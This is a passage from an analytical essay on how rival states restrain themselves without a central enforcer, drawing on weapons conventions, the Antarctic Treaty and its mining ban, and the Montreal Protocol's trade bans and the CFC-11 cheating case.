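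The group has one session left, which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists for 7–11 December 2026. The convention's members hold their annual meeting on 14–16 December and a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Even an agreement would not bring inspectors. The draft would create bodies to review new science and promote cooperation, but leave verification to another working group. More than half a century after the convention was signed, its members are still deciding whether to discuss a binding system of checks.

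Until members of the Biological Weapons Convention have a way to check compliance, accusations come mainly from national intelligence agencies. The U.S. State Department's annual compliance report (2025) covers China, North Korea, Iran and Russia under the convention. The department accuses North Korea of running "a dedicated, national-level offensive" programme, according to Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025). It is more guarded about some of the others. The Washington Times (2025) reports concerns over Iranian and Russian research, and over Chinese military work on toxins that uses AI. In 2021 the department had said outright that Russia had an offensive programme and was violating the convention, in a passage quoted in a congressional text on GovInfo.

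Outsiders cannot check these findings. The same intelligence services missed most of Biopreparat for sixteen years and reported weapons in Iraq that did not exist, so their judgements deserve attention but are not proof.

Guthrie nevertheless regards the convention as an underlying success, because biological weapons have spread less widely than many people feared, and he gives the treaty much of the credit. It had 189 parties in 2025, few of which are known to have cheated on a large scale, although South Africa ran a smaller secret programme in the 1980s. But this record could reflect armies' lack of interest in such weapons, or programmes that nobody has found.

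The convention is probably why no government now admits to having biological weapons. Indifference to the weapons would not have had this effect alone. A government that breaks the ban has to work in secret, so it cannot easily train its soldiers to use the weapons or threaten anyone with them. The ban therefore makes a violation less useful, even when nobody discovers it.

### Chemical weapons, with inspectors

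The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993 and in force since 1997, bans a related class of weapon and, unlike the biological treaty, has a system for checking compliance. Both treaties define a weapon by its purpose. Parties to the chemical convention must declare their stocks and relevant factories to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, whose staff inspect them. The convention has 193 parties, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*.

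Inspectors watched the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents, which ended in July 2023 when the United States eliminated its last munitions. Neither Washington nor Moscow had to rely on the other's assurances about those stocks. Many armies had bought, stored and in some cases used chemical weapons, so giving them up was a deeper commitment than the biological ban. Inspection helps to explain why states agreed to it, though doubts about the military value of gas after the Cold War surely contributed too.

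Breaches continued all the same. Chemical weapons have killed thousands of people since 1993 (Erath, 2026, *Time To Fund the OPCW*). In 2022 the United States accused Iran, Myanmar, Russia and Syria of failing to keep their commitments (Rosa Hernández and Quinn, 2022, *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*).

Syria is the best-documented case. In August 2013, rockets filled with sarin, a nerve agent, killed hundreds of people in the Damascus suburb of Ghouta. The United States threatened to attack, and Russia then brokered a deal under which Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and surrendered about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Bashar al-Assad's regime kept part of its capability. Its aircraft dropped chlorine on rebel-held towns, and in April 2017 it used sarin again at Khan Shaykhun.

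A joint panel of the UN and the OPCW blamed the government for that attack within seven months, much faster than in the case of Biopreparat. But an attack, unlike a hidden store, leaves victims and traces in the soil. In August 2026, nearly thirteen years after Syria had joined, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 chemical munitions left over from the old programme. This was possible because Assad had fallen in December 2024 and the new government was cooperating.

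Russia used its Security Council veto in November 2017 to end the joint panel. The OPCW has no vetoes, and in June 2018 its members voted by a large majority to let its own staff identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. In 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. These steps did not disarm Assad, but they show that rivals can keep an investigation going over a great power's objection if their rules allow majority decisions.

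Britain regards Russia as the gravest threat to the convention. The Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, a speech from November 2026, cites the 2018 nerve agent attack in England that led to the death of Dawn Sturgess and the 2020 poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. It also says that Russian troops are using toxic chemicals on the battlefield in Ukraine. A Ukrainian national report published that month identified the chemicals as riot control agents, such as tear gas, which the convention allows police to use but forbids as a method of warfare. Russia denies the accusations.

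In the speech, Britain cited the OPCW's confirmation that the Ukrainian investigation had met the organisation's methodological standards. That is weaker evidence than an independent finding of responsibility, which Britain requested as the next step. But review by outside specialists makes the accusation more credible than an assertion by Kyiv or London alone.

### What inspectors can and cannot find

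Inspectors are good at checking what a government has declared. They can count shells, watch a furnace burn them and confirm that a factory makes what its owner says it makes. Inspections give honest states a way to prove they are honest, which the United States did not have after 1969. They also make lying harder, since a false declaration has to match the fuel bills, shipping records and chemical traces that inspectors may see.

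Inspection coverage is thin, however. In its speech, Britain welcomed a return to 241 industrial inspections a year, and roughly 5,000 plants are open to inspection. If inspectors chose plants evenly, each could expect a visit about once in twenty years, though in practice they go more often to the most sensitive ones. Undeclared sites get no routine visits. The convention lets any party demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another's territory, but no party has done so. Governments may fear retaliatory demands, or the embarrassment of finding nothing.

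Each of these limits is tighter for biological weapons. A chemical arsenal fit for war weighs hundreds of tonnes and needs large stores. Microbes multiply, so a programme can keep a few vials and grow the rest when it wants them. Even excellent inspectors might therefore certify a country as clean a few weeks before it could have a weapon. Inspectors would probably have had a better chance of catching Biopreparat, because its plants were huge and many were built for a war that would need tonnes of agent.

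Governments have one tool that covers alleged use of both chemical and biological weapons. The UN Secretary-General can send experts to investigate, under rules that have not changed since 1990. In October 2026 Russia, China and 16 other countries asked for a review of those rules, as Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026) reported. An update makes sense because laboratory methods have improved so much since 1990, but it could also give governments under suspicion more say over who investigates them and how. The mechanism does not cover secret production, so it could not have exposed Biopreparat before any Soviet use of a weapon.

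Inspection also doesn't settle who will act on a finding. After the 2017 sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun, the United States fired cruise missiles at a Syrian air base, and it struck Syria again a year later, with Britain and France, after another chemical attack. After the 2018 Salisbury poisoning, Western governments identified the nerve agent within days and the OPCW's laboratories confirmed it within weeks. But Russia, unlike Syria, had nuclear weapons, and those governments went no further than expelling diplomats and imposing sanctions.

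## Antarctica: does restraint hold only while the prize is small?

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 lets its main parties inspect one another's sites at any time, a right that no party to the Biological Weapons Convention has. The treaty and a later protocol govern a continent rather than a technology, but they forbid particular uses of technology there, including military bases, weapons tests and mining. These bans have lasted for decades with rival states monitoring one another and no world enforcer, but this may be because no state much wanted to do what they forbid.

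### The quarrel before 1959

Seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica: Argentina, Australia, Britain, Chile, France, New Zealand and Norway. The Argentine, British and Chilean claims overlapped on the Antarctic Peninsula, which extends towards South America. In February 1952 Argentine sailors there fired machine guns over the heads of a British party that was landing supplies.

The United States and the Soviet Union recognized none of the claims. Each said it had a "basis of claim", a right to claim some or all of the continent later, but neither has ever specified which part, according to *What Can the United States Do to Counter Growing Chinese and Russian Influence in Antarctica?*, a CSIS analysis by William Muntean, a former head of American Antarctic policy.

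Scientists made a settlement easier to reach. *Antarctic Treaty* (Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2013) traces the treaty to the research programme that became the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, in which twelve countries worked in Antarctica. The Soviet Union built stations on land that Australia claimed. It had no plans to leave when the year ended, and Australia could not evict it. The twelve governments signed the treaty on 1 December 1959, and it took effect in June 1961.

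### Freezing the question of ownership

Article I of the Antarctic Treaty reserves Antarctica for peaceful purposes and prohibits military bases, fortifications, manoeuvres and weapons tests, though soldiers may help with research (Umweltbundesamt, *Text of the Antarctic Treaty*). Article V bans nuclear explosions and the dumping of radioactive waste. The rules apply south of 60°S but leave states' rights on the high seas untouched, so they restrict navies much less than they restrict bases.

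Article IV leaves ownership undecided. By signing, a state does not give up its claim or its basis for one, and it need not recognize any other state's claim. Nothing a state does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim, and no state may make a new claim or enlarge an old one.

Before 1959, a country could cite its huts and post offices as evidence of ownership, so its rivals had a reason to build their own. Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty removes that reason and, in the terms of the earlier games, lowers the payoff from a breach, because a garrison would give a country no legal title. The article is also this history's clearest case of option preservation, because later governments can still decide who owns the continent, or that nobody does.

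| Position | What the freeze gives | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina, Britain and Chile, with overlapping claims | Each keeps its claim without having to defend it by force | None can win the dispute by occupying the land |
| Australia, France, New Zealand and Norway | No other state can acquire title to the land they claim | They cannot keep foreign stations out |
| The United States and Russia | Access to the whole continent and a right to claim later | They cannot use that right while the treaty lasts |
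| Later arrivals such as China and India | Freedom to build stations anywhere | They cannot make any claim while the treaty lasts |

Delay favours whoever expects to be stronger when the question reopens. China had no Antarctic station in 1959 and now has five, three of them opened since 2009, according to CSIS's *Antarctic Monitoring Tools in Action*. It would bargain from a much stronger position today than in 1959. Muntean also observes that Russia and China have or plan stations in all seven claimed sectors and in the unclaimed one, Marie Byrd Land. These stations are legal, and they may also be a hedge against the end of the freeze.

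### Inspection by any party

Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty gives the right of inspection to the 29 current consultative parties, which are the twelve original signatories and the states that have since earned a vote through substantial research in Antarctica. Each can send its own observers, who have "complete freedom of access at any time" to every station, and can observe any area from the air. States must also give advance notice of expeditions, stations and any military personnel they bring.

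The Soviet Union accepted inspections in Antarctica while refusing comparable ones at home. The transparency-security trade-off barely arose, because Antarctica contained no factories or missile sites that inspection could expose to attack. The case fits Coe and Vaynman's theory well, but for the same reason it offers little guidance on inspecting places where states do keep secrets.

No authority acts on what observers find. NTI's *Antarctic Treaty* notes that the treaty has a secretariat in Buenos Aires but no administrative body to oversee compliance. A dispute goes to the International Court of Justice only if every party to the dispute agrees.

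The arrangement has nevertheless survived a war between two countries with overlapping claims. When Argentina and Britain fought over the Falkland Islands in 1982, neither carried the fighting into the treaty area. The last Argentine garrison surrendered on Southern Thule, an island just north of the 60° line. The treaty was probably more than a formality for those two countries, since they wanted the same land and had already come close to bloodshed over it.

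### From mining rules to a mining ban

The 1959 treaty does not mention minerals. Governments spent six years in the 1980s writing rules for extracting them and adopted a minerals convention in Wellington in June 1988. The convention was based on the assumption that mining could be compatible with protecting the environment, and it set out how states would decide whether to allow mining.

On 22 May 1989 the Australian prime minister, Bob Hawke, announced that Australia would not sign the convention. The Strategist's *The Madrid Protocol at 25* says that he went against his officials' advice, under pressure that included criticism from the opposition leader, John Howard. Two oil spills that year, from an Argentine supply ship off the Peninsula and from the *Exxon Valdez* in Alaska, had also turned many people against drilling in Antarctica. France joined Australia in August. The convention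 could not take effect without the countries that claimed territory, so the refusal by Australia and France stopped it, and no state ever ratified it.

The Protocol on Environmental Protection, usually called the Madrid Protocol, replaced it. Governments negotiated the protocol in just under a year and adopted it on 4 October 1991, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol*. Article 7 bans "any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research". The protocol entered into force in January 1998, after all 26 states that were consultative parties in 1991 had ratified it.

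Two middle-sized powers had overturned an agreement that both superpowers had signed, without threatening anyone. But no company was mining in Antarctica or close to doing so, so they were asking others to give up only a future possibility. Australia also had its own interest in stopping the convention, which might have let foreigners mine land that it claimed.

### What becomes possible in 2048

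People often say that the mining ban expires in 2048. It has no expiry date. Until January 2048, only a unanimous decision of the consultative parties can lift it. After that a second route opens, with several steps:

1. Any consultative party can ask for a conference to review the Protocol.
2. A majority at the conference must vote for the change, including three quarters of the 26 consultative parties of 1991, which means at least 20 of them.
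3. The change must include a binding system for deciding whether and how to allow mining, and this system must protect every state's position under Article IV.
4. Three quarters of the consultative parties must then ratify the change, including all 26 from 1991.

Each of those 26 states keeps a veto at the last step. Of today's 29 consultative parties, only Bulgaria, Ukraine and the Czech Republic lack one.

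The Protocol also has an exit clause, which the United States insisted on during the negotiations. If a change to the mining ban is adopted but does not take effect within three years, any party may give notice and leave two years later, according to the text in Biodiversity Center of Japan's *The Antarctic Treaty*. At least 20 of the 1991 parties would first have to vote for mining, and even if a conference did so in 2048, no state could leave by this route before about 2053. A state that left would still be bound by Article IV and could not acquire title to the place where it drilled.

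The 1959 treaty itself has been easier to leave since June 1991. Any consultative party can call a review conference, which can approve an amendment with only a majority of the parties present and a majority of the consultative parties. If the amendment has not entered into force two years later, any party may withdraw on two years' notice. No state has called such a conference in those 35 years.

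### Did anyone give up something valuable?

Sceptics suspect that governments promise only what they already meant to do, and they have a strong case on the military articles. Antarctica is far from anywhere that either superpower wanted to attack or defend, and there is little sign that their armed forces badly wanted bases there.

The value of the minerals is harder to judge. In February 2020 Rosgeo, a Russian state geological company, announced that the seabed around Antarctica might hold 70 billion tons of oil and gas, or roughly 500 billion barrels (*Using Cape Town as a launchpad, Russia boasts of supergiant oil fields*, Daily Maverick, South Africa, 2021). That would last nearly fourteen years at a world consumption of about 100 million barrels of oil a day. But the figure is for potential resources, which surveys suggest might exist. Antarctica has no proven reserves, which are deposits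 that someone has found and could extract at a profit.

Extraction costs are also guesswork, because no company has produced oil there. A rig would have to survive icebergs and months of darkness, far from any large port. As an invented example, if oil sells for $80 a barrel and Antarctic oil would cost $120 to produce, the ban forgoes no profit. If better equipment and less sea ice cut the cost to $60, a field of one billion barrels would yield a $20 billion profit for whoever broke the ban. According to Daily Maverick (2025), cold and distance are unlikely to protect the continent for ever, since the fast-warming Peninsula is fairly close to the Chilean port of Puerto Williams.

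Governments have acted as if the minerals might one day be worth having. They spent six years negotiating mining rules, and the United States insisted on a way out of the later mining ban. In October 2025 Ukraine announced that Russia had arrested a Ukrainian marine biologist, Leonid Pshenichnov, in Crimea. Walters reports in *US Senate chair* that, according to an alleged translation of the original charges, he was accused of supporting marine reserves that would prevent Russia from exploiting Antarctic oil and gas. Ukrainian officials confirmed that the charges had mentioned this, but said that prosecutors later changed them. If the translation is accurate, part of the Russian state thought the oil valuable enough to prosecute him over it.

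Fleets already sell krill, the small crustaceans that penguins and whales eat, for fish feed and omega-3 supplements. A separate 27-member commission, CCAMLR, manages fishing in the Southern Ocean and decides by consensus. It never banned krill fishing, but it limited the catch in the south-west Atlantic to 620,000 tonnes a year, less than 1% of the krill there, according to estimates in The Fish Site. UA.News' *CCAMLR fails to agree on marine protected areas and krill rules* reports that the catch rose from 125,826 tonnes in 2009 to the full limit in the 2025–26 season.

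The catch limit has begun to restrict fishing, and so far it has held. The fishery closed months early for the first time in August 2025, and closed early again on 12 August 2026. According to CCC Chile, Norway, which has one of the two main fleets, proposed nearly doubling the limit in 2025. It failed to get an increase that year and again in 2026. The closures are better evidence of restraint than the mining ban, because boats stopped fishing when they could have continued at a profit. But the limit is also easy to police, because the fishery has only about 11 vessels.

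A second krill rule, in force since 2009, spread the catch across the region so that boats would not strip the waters where penguins feed. It lapsed in 2024 after China and Russia blocked its renewal, as *China and Russia Threaten a Fundamental Principle of the Antarctic Treaty* (Bloom, Press and Goldsworthy, 2024) recounts. The overall catch limit survived because it stays in place until every member agrees to change it, whereas the spreading rule needed every member's agreement to continue.

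The same voting rule has stopped new marine reserves. CCAMLR committed to a network of them in 2009 but has created only two, the second in 2016. In October 2026 China and Russia again blocked a reserve of 456,000 square kilometres that Argentina and Chile want near the Peninsula. China offered its own plan for a smaller reserve in East Antarctica, where boats could still catch krill for part of each year. That reserve would expire after 20 years unless all members agreed to renew, amend or replace it, according to Daily Maverick's *China proposes its own Antarctic marine protected area* (2026). One country could therefore end it with the same veto that can keep the mining ban in place.

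### Surveys, stations and a stalled meeting

Russia has surveyed the Antarctic seabed almost every year since the mining ban took effect, but it was unusually secretive about the latest known survey. Russia disclosed in a report to the treaty parties' 2026 meeting that Rosgeo's ship, the *Akademik Alexander Karpinsky*, had done seismic work off Marie Byrd Land in the 2024–25 season, using sound waves to map rock below the seabed. Daily Maverick's *Drunk Bond villain, no passport?* (2026) found that public tracking data had placed the ship in the Baltic at the time. That position was probably faked, since an Estonian official had already confirmed one false signal from the ship in September 2024.

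Other states therefore learned of the survey more than a year after it ended, and only because Russia reported it. Article VII would not have helped much, because it lets observers board ships only where they load or unload in Antarctica, and a survey ship can avoid inspection by staying at sea.

Russia calls the work science, and seismic surveys can serve both research and oil exploration. But Rosgeo said in 2020 that its aim was to assess the shelf's oil and gas prospects. Alan Hemmings, a specialist in Antarctic law whom Walters interviewed, considers this prospecting, which breaches the Madrid Protocol but not the 1959 treaty. The United States imposed sanctions on the ship in February 2024. Yet Walters reports that, as of March 2026, no state had formally raised the surveys at the parties' annual meeting. Rivals can hardly restrain one another if they won't call out a breach. However,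 they may be waiting to protest until someone drills, since a survey removes nothing from the seabed.

There is less evidence for the suspicions about military use. The Soufan Center (2026) reports claims that four Chinese stations can support China's satellite navigation system and that a fifth could intercept signals from Australia and New Zealand. Scientists and soldiers can use the same antenna, so an inspector who sees it may not learn who uses the data. Hemmings calls the evidence of military intelligence work by China and Russia "weak" and says that some American research once attracted the same suspicion. In January 2026 American officials inspected Australian, Chinese, Indian and Russian stations unannounced, their first inspection in six years. A country without the ships and aircraft to reach a station can make little use of its right to inspect.

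When the parties met in Hiroshima in May 2026, they welcomed the American report, according to the *Host Country Communiqué* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2026). They also agreed unanimously to create two small protected areas. But *Antarctic Treaty Meeting in Hiroshima Fails to Reach Accord* (Jiji Press, 2026) reported that China and Russia opposed special protection for the emperor penguin, and the meeting did not agree to give Canada, Belarus or Turkey a vote. An annex finished in 2005 on who pays for environmental emergencies is still not in force. The parties find it very hard to add new restraints, but they have not repealed the main existing ones.

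### What would settle the question

Nobody can tell whether the mining ban is robust until breaking it would be profitable. The decisive evidence would be a state leaving a deposit alone for ten or twenty years when it could extract it at a profit. If the state drilled and others stopped it with sanctions or by closing their ports, that would also support the case for decentralized restraint. If it drilled and the others only protested, that would show the ban had lasted because the oil was too expensive to extract.

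There would be some warning before oil production began, because it needs drilling ships, supply bases and tankers built for ice, which take years to prepare and are much harder to hide than one survey vessel. If a government ordered such equipment while still calling its work scientific, that would show the ban was about to face its first real test.

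## The Montreal Protocol: can a treaty make joining pay?

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted chemicals that companies were already making and selling, whereas nobody has ever mined Antarctica. Giving up chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, meant closing a working business. CFCs cooled refrigerators, propelled hairspray and blew the bubbles in insulating foam. They were cheap, did not burn and were not poisonous, and by the mid-1980s the world was using about a million tonnes a year.

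CFCs are stable enough to reach the stratosphere intact, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine atoms. One chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules, because it pulls an oxygen atom off an ozone molecule, passes it to a loose oxygen atom, and is then free to react again. Ozone absorbs radiation that causes skin cancer and cataracts. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned of the danger in 1974, and in 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica disappeared every spring. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, the loss is worst there because icy clouds speed up the reactions and a ring of winds traps the cold air.

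Protecting the ozone layer invites free riding, in which a country benefits from others' restraint without restraining itself. CFCs spread through the whole atmosphere, so every country gains when any country cuts its emissions. A country that keeps emitting while others cut still gets nearly all the protection, and it may also attract the factories that others close.

### The treaty's machinery

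The first limits were modest. Industrial countries had to freeze their use of the main CFCs at 1986 levels, then cut it by a fifth from 1993 and by half from 1998. In 1990 the parties agreed to end the use of these CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996.

They could move that fast because of an unusual voting rule. Members can tighten the schedule for a chemical already on the list by a two-thirds majority, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the rest. The change binds every member without fresh ratification. In practice members have agreed by consensus, but a country that wants to obstruct knows the others could outvote it, which isn't possible in the Antarctic fisheries commission. Adding a new chemical is slower because it takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

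Article 4 of the *1987 Montreal Protocol* restricts trade with non-parties. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-parties in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. Later in 1993, members also had to stop importing products that contain CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners, from non-parties. Members considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics, but decided that customs officers could not identify them. A non-party that met the treaty's limits could be exempt from the bans.

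Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person had ten more years to comply, and they gave up CFCs in 2010. The delay let smugglers earn large profits by moving CFCs from countries that could still make them legally to countries that could not.

India and China did not think extra time was enough. Both were planning for hundreds of millions of new refrigerators and saw no reason to pay for a problem that richer countries had caused. In 1990 members created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of switching, such as the added cost of building a factory that does not use CFCs. This is a side payment, meaning money, technology or security given to a party so that it benefits from restraint. Seven developing and seven industrial countries sit on the Fund's executive committee, so neither donors nor recipients control it. Four agencies, including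 the World Bank, carry out the projects, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Expanding the Watch*.

The procedure for members that miss their targets also relies on money. The country itself, another member or the Secretariat can report the problem. A committee of ten members then works out a plan, and the full meeting can offer help, issue a caution or suspend the country's rights under the treaty. Russia tested this procedure in 1995, when it announced that it would miss the 1996 deadline. Members restricted its exports of the chemicals and paid to close its factories, which stopped production at the end of 2000. A great power was openly in breach for almost five years, and the other members did not respond by going back to CFCs.

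### How trade bans can tip countries in

Scott Barrett, an economist at Columbia University, argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the trade bans changed the kind of problem countries faced in protecting the ozone layer. According to the summary of his account in Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, the market left to outsiders shrank as more countries joined, until staying out cost more than joining.

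In an invented example, ten identical countries each decide whether to give up CFCs. Giving them up costs a country 5 and gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 1, so staying out saves it 4. If all ten join, each gets 10 − 5 = 5, but a country that stays out while the other nine join gets 9.

Now suppose every member bans trade with outsiders, and each ban costs an outsider 0.8. If *k* other countries have joined, a country that stays out loses 0.8*k* in trade and saves 4. Joining pays when 0.8*k* is more than 4, so more than five others must have joined.

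| Other countries in | Payoff from staying out, no trade bans | Payoff from staying out, with trade bans | Payoff from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.6 | −1 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 6 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 9 | 9 | 1.8 | 5 |

Without trade bans, staying out is better by 4 in every row, as in the prisoner's dilemma. With trade bans, the example becomes an assurance game for ten players. No country wants to join first, but once six have joined, the remaining four want to follow. Full membership and no membership are both stable. In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) find more generally that linking trade to a global public good produces, at best, a coordination game, so countries still have to reach the good outcome together.

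Two parts of the real treaty helped with that. First, it took effect only after at least eleven countries with two thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it. In the example, a rule requiring seven ratifications would remove the risk of joining alone, and the seventh country would gain from joining because it would have six partners. Second, the treaty included side payments, which also lower the tipping point. In the example, a payment of 1.6 to each new member cuts the saving from staying out to 2.4, so a country gains by joining once more than three others are in.

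The example also shows when trade bans fail. If each ban costs an outsider less than about 0.44, even nine of them cost it less than the 4 it saves by staying out, and the treaty never tips. Bans can also fail if the technology is more tempting. If staying out saved 8, nine bans at 0.8 each would cost an outsider only 7.2, so it would still stay out.

A threat to stop trading also has to be believable, since members lose trade as well. Barrett thinks the threat was believable for CFCs, because if a member had kept trading with countries outside the treaty, its own industry would have moved to those countries. But in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) warned that trade restrictions strong enough to enforce a general climate treaty might lack credibility and legitimacy, and he recommended separate agreements for individual gases instead.

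Direct evidence for the tipping account is thin, because nearly every country joined and members rarely had to apply the trade bans. The most cited example is South Korea, which had been expanding its own production but exported refrigerators and cars to countries inside the treaty. It joined in 1992. India and China fit the account less well. The bans were in the 1987 text, yet both countries held out until the Fund existed, with China joining in 1991 and India in 1992. For countries with large home markets, the Fund's money probably mattered more than the bans.

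### Would it have happened anyway?

By its own government's estimates, the United States was not in a prisoner's dilemma, because it stood to gain from cutting emissions whatever other countries did. In the late 1980s the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had made the cuts alone, the estimated benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion. These estimates depend heavily on the value the agency put on lives saved far in the future, but acting alone would have been worthwhile even if the benefits were a tenth as large.

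That explains American leadership and weakens the idea that the treaty succeeded only because of its design, but it does not explain why other countries joined. Britain and France, which had large producers, resisted deep cuts until 1987, and the Soviet Union insisted on a clause letting it finish factories it was already building. Self-interest and tipping can also work together. If six of the ten countries in the example would give up CFCs regardless, the trade bans would persuade the other four to join.

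Another explanation is that the chemical industry had found other products to sell. DuPont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, announced its support for international limits in 1986. CFCs were a small part of its sales, and a ban would create a market for more expensive products that it was better placed to make than most of its competitors.

The dates support only part of this story. DuPont had looked for substitutes in the 1970s but largely stopped around 1980, because nobody would pay more for them while CFCs were legal. In early March 1988, six months after the treaty was signed, it still told American senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. Later that month, after a panel of scientists reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere as well, it promised to stop making CFCs. So the prospect of cheap substitutes made the treaty easier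 to accept, but the treaty also created much of the demand that made them cheap. Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) gives much of the credit to the expert panels set up under the treaty, in which engineers from competing firms worked out how quickly each use could change.

Bills introduced in the US Congress in 1987 would have restricted imports from countries that did not control the chemicals. European and Japanese exporters could not ignore that threat, and it surely made negotiators take the talks more seriously. A believer in central enforcement might cite this pressure as support, but the bills threatened to close only one market, though a large one, and did not bring in China or India. Under the treaty, every member closes its market to outsiders, so the penalty does not depend on a single government.

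Downs and his colleagues may have been right to doubt the treaty's depth at its first step. That doubt is harder to sustain for the later steps, since within five years members went from promising to halve their use of CFCs to promising to end it. These deeper commitments still fit the group's broader argument, because this treaty had stronger penalties than most.

### The foam makers of eastern China

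The most serious known cheating took place among countries that had joined the treaty. Except for a few minor uses, no country was supposed to make CFC-11, a gas once used to blow foam, after 2010. Old foam and equipment still leaked it, but its concentration in the air should have fallen faster and faster.

In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and his colleagues reported that the decline in the gas's atmospheric concentration had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, to 67,000 tonnes a year in 2014–16. The uncertainty in the increase was large, at 5,000 tonnes either way, but leaks from old products could not plausibly explain it, so someone was making the gas again.

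Matthew Rigby and his colleagues traced much of the increase in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019). They used stations on islands in South Korea and Japan, which record a spike when the wind carries polluted air from the mainland, and ran weather models backwards to find where that air had been. Emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. That was at least 40–60% of the global increase. Few stations were close enough to other industrial regions to locate the rest.

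The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had meanwhile sent people to ask Chinese foam makers what they used. In July 2018 it reported that 18 companies had admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. The Chinese government inspected factories, destroyed illegal plants and prosecuted some owners, though it reported finding only a few producers. In 2021 Montzka's team showed that global CFC-11 emissions had fallen by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to about 52,000. A companion study led by Sunyoung Park found that emissions from eastern China had returned to their earlier level.

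Detection therefore took about six years, and the breach lasted about seven. An extra 13,000 tonnes a year for seven years comes to about 91,000 tonnes, far less than the world released in a single year in the late 1980s. More of the gas is still trapped in new foam and will leak for decades. Continued emissions would have delayed the ozone layer's recovery, but detection came soon enough to prevent serious harm.

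Biopreparat took much longer to come to light, even though the Soviet programme was far larger than a few foam workshops. CFC-11 was easier to detect because it escapes into the air, where scientists in Hawaii and South Korea could measure it without entering a Chinese factory. The transparency-security trade-off therefore hardly arose. The scientists had no power to inspect, and they worked mostly outside the treaty's formal procedure, whose staff depend on what governments report.

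No country imposed trade sanctions on China. Publicity, pressure at the treaty's meetings and Chinese policing all came within a few months, so their effects are hard to separate. But only the Chinese state could enter the factories and close them. Restraint worked here because China was willing to enforce it at home, and probably because Chinese officials had not ordered the cheating.

### What the air shows now

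Members have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the 2022 scientific assessment projected the ozone layer would return to its 1980 condition by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The full version of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

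The Antarctic ozone hole of 2026 was the largest in a decade, after an unusually small one the year before. A strong ring of polar winds caused most of the difference. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) quotes a NASA scientist's estimate that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if chlorine had still been at its level in the year 2000.

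A legal gap may matter more than the weather. The treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because its designers expected production to decline and little to leak. But Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research which found that this use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024. About 3.6% of the chemicals leak, compared with the 0.5% that members had assumed, and this could delay the ozone layer's recovery in the middle latitudes by six to eleven years.

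The Kigali Amendment of 2016 deals with a problem that the treaty helped to cause. Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm ozone but can warm the climate thousands of times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. By 2016 their use was growing by 10–15% a year. *The Kigali Amendment* (Ozone Secretariat, 2026) sets out the required cuts, measured against each country's baseline. Industrial countries began in 2019 and must cut HFCs by 85% by 2036. Most developing countries began in 2024 and must cut them by 80% by 2045, while a smaller group, mainly hot countries, begins in 2028 and has until 2047 to cut them by 85%. The Secretariat projects that the amendment will avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

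World production and use of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and almost all members have met their first targets. For developing countries, meeting the first target is weak evidence of restraint so far. Their baselines include an allowance for the older chemicals they were still replacing, so many could meet it without cutting HFCs.

allAfrica's *Rwanda: Kigali Amendment Ratification Nears 90%* reports that 176 of the 198 parties had ratified by November 2026. This is a useful check on Barrett's account, because the ban on trading HFCs with countries outside the amendment does not begin until 2033, so most governments joined with no trade penalty in force. They may have anticipated the penalty, wanted the money and the climate benefit, or trusted a treaty that had worked before.

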